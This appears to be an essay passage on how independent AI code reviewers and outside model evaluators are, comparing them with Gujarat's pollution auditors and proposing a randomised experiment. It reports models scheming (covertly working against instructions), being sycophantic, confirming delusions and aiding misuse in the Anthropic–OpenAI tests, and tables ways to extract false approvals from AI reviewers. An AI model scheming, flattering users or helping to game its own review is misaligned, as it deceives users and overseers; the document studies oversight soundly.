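*Section 2.2 Definition of V&V and IV&V*, part of a Malaysian government guide, requires all three at every stage from requirements to maintenance.

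Using a reviewer from another model family adds technical independence, but less than it seems to, because models from different developers share many errors. It doesn't add the other two kinds of independence, which depend on who makes the decisions in this table.

| Decision | How a company could obtain a false approval |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | Try several models and keep the most lenient |
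| Who pays | Allow too little computing time for the reviewer to run tests |
| Who sets the standard for approval | Tell the reviewer to report only severe faults |
| What the reviewer may see | Leave out the specification or the failed test runs |
| Who can overrule the verdict | Ignore a rejection, or repeat the review until it approves |

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence that these decisions affect verdicts comes from human reviewers. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants, which they ran with the state regulator. They moved about half of the plants, chosen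 at random, to a reformed system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of an audit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which usually was not enough.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen.
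4. In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks.

Near the end, the researchers also had the colleges back-check a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors under that system had reported 73% of airborne particle readings as just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) and only 7% as above it. The back-checks found 19% just under the limit and 59% above it.

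The next table covers all the air and water pollutants and is calculated from the paper's regression results.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to back-checks | 44% | 39% |
| Readings above the limit, according to auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |
| Gap as a share of true violations | 65% | 14% |

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The last row roughly corresponds to a false approval rate. It may be too low, because any false reports of violations would cancel out some of the false reports of compliance.

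Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more truthfully under the reformed system, so the effect did not come from better auditors joining it. Plants in the reformed group also responded, cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed group received all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could still bribe its auditor if higher pay were the only change. With back-checks alone, an auditor who wanted the plant's business again would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment alone would not help if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements. Non-experimental evidence suggests that the second-year bonus had some effect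 of its own.

### What carries over to language models

People who deploy language models as reviewers can select a lenient one, although the model itself earns no fee and does not compete for the next contract. If a company tries ten prompts and keeps the one that approves the most work, the result resembles a plant shopping for a lenient auditor, even if nobody at the company intends to cheat.

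A company can also repeat the review until the work passes. The strictest models on BOBA-Bench approve about 40% of wrong work. If a reviewer with that rate gave independent verdicts, it would approve a wrong piece of work at least once in three attempts 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). Repeated verdicts from one model are correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still exceed 40% unless the model always gave the same verdict on the same work.

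Tuning gives a company finer control over the reviewer. A reviewer trained on the company's past decisions to ship or abandon code will learn the company's standard, including the mistakes in those decisions.

For an AI reviewer, the computing budget corresponds to the auditors' flat fee. Many auditors in Gujarat could not afford to take full measurements at the market price for an audit. Similarly, an AI reviewer cannot check a program's behaviour if it receives only the changed lines and cannot run them. An outside body could set a minimum budget and list the material that every reviewer must receive.

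Random back-checks would measure an AI reviewer's error rates and give the people who choose and instruct the model a reason to want accurate verdicts. The prospect of being checked would not make a model with fixed weights more careful, as it might a human reviewer.

These reforms are also limited because none of them would make reviewers better at finding errors. The auditors in Gujarat could measure pollution accurately but had reasons not to report it. The reviewers on BOBA-Bench could barely tell correct code from wrong code, and they would still struggle to do so at a separate institution.

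### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) describes simulated scenarios testing how the models handled abuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation. The companies gave each other special access with some safety filters relaxed.

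Neither company found a seriously misaligned model. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Claude models were more cautious but often sycophantic, and sometimes confirmed users' delusions. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates of scheming (covertly working against instructions), and that the average was below 25%.

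*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's half of the exercise, reports that o3 did better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most dimensions. This suggests that Anthropic did not rig its tests in its own favour. But the exercise does not show whether outside review is more accurate than internal review. There was no answer key for how each model should score, so nobody could calculate a false approval rate. The scenarios were also deliberately extreme, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday behaviour.

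The two companies had technical independence but only limited managerial independence, because each needed the other's permission to test its models. Soon afterwards, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. In mutual review, a rival gains commercially from finding faults, but it may hold back if it expects the other company to review its models next.

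### Outside evaluators inside the company

Since then, companies have begun to let outside evaluators into their offices and internal systems. These evaluators assess models and safety practices, not individual patches or papers, but the same five decisions determine how independent they are.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need such access because testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late for some risks. A model may already have caused harm while the company was using it internally, and some risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research has a stake in this argument because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

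In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic chief executive Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is an awkward fit. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the work and that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet. The researchers in Gujarat introduced pooled funding. There were also no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

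The second evaluator, the nonprofit METR, has more freedom to publish. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR sent six people and that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions. Anthropic can still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said this protected information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions mattered, and it did. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't use it to check the conclusions.

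Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks several kinds of independence. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. It acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. Gyges wrote this a month before the evaluators started work. Their right to publish makes it harder to dismiss them quietly, but it doesn't give them the authority of a bank supervisor, whom a bank cannot dismiss.

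### Proposals for compulsory testing

A law could provide that authority. On November 30, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements, including mandatory testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier AI company. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that government agencies or third parties they license would do the testing. The government could block a release, or internal training and use, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Amodei argues that voluntary commitments are not enough because one company that ignores them can put the public at risk.

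Licensing alone would not make the testers independent. Gujarat's auditors already needed certification from the regulator, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for filing inaccurate reports. They also could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. They still concealed most violations when the plants chose and paid them. If AI companies could pick and pay their own licensed testers, the law would recreate much of that system.

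Most critics object more to who is designing the rules than to outside testing. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race it wants to slow. Noah (2026) argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* for regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a chilly reception outside the company. It may also be some time before there is a law. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes.

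### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to give the same model the same work to review while varying only the institution in charge. Results from reviewers in other model families are at best a proxy, because the same people still control the review. A separate institution could help much more than those results suggest if companies use that control to obtain approvals, but it might add nothing if they don't.

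Researchers could settle this by adapting the Gujarat design. They would recruit software teams whose agents write patches, pay the teams for each approved patch, and use hidden tests to determine which patches are wrong. Every team would use the same version of the same reviewer. The researchers would then randomise four conditions separately:

1. The team or an outside body writes the reviewer's instructions and sets its threshold.
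2. The team or an outside body decides what material the reviewer receives.
3. The team may or may not repeat a review or overrule a rejection.
4. An outside body does or does not recheck a random 20% of approved patches and fine the team for faults.

Randomising each condition separately gives 16 combinations and, unlike the Gujarat experiment, would show which conditions matter. Also measuring false rejections and collecting graded scores would show whether outside control made the reviewer more accurate or only stricter.

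The experiment would be feasible. If outside control of the instructions lowered the false approval rate from 77% to 67%, the researchers would need about 310 wrong patches on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% significance level, if verdicts were independent. But verdicts within a team will be correlated because they are all made under the same instructions. With 20 wrong patches per team and a correlation of 0.05, the researchers would need 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many patches, or about 610 patches from 30 teams on each side. The same 60 teams could test all four conditions, since each condition would apply to half of them. Testing whether two conditions reinforce each other, as Duflo and colleagues believe they did in Gujarat, would take about four times as many teams for an effect of the same size.

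A fifth condition could give half of the teams a reviewer from the author's model family and the other half a reviewer of similar ability from another family. The experiment would then measure both institutional and model independence on the same work, and show whether one reduces the need for the other.
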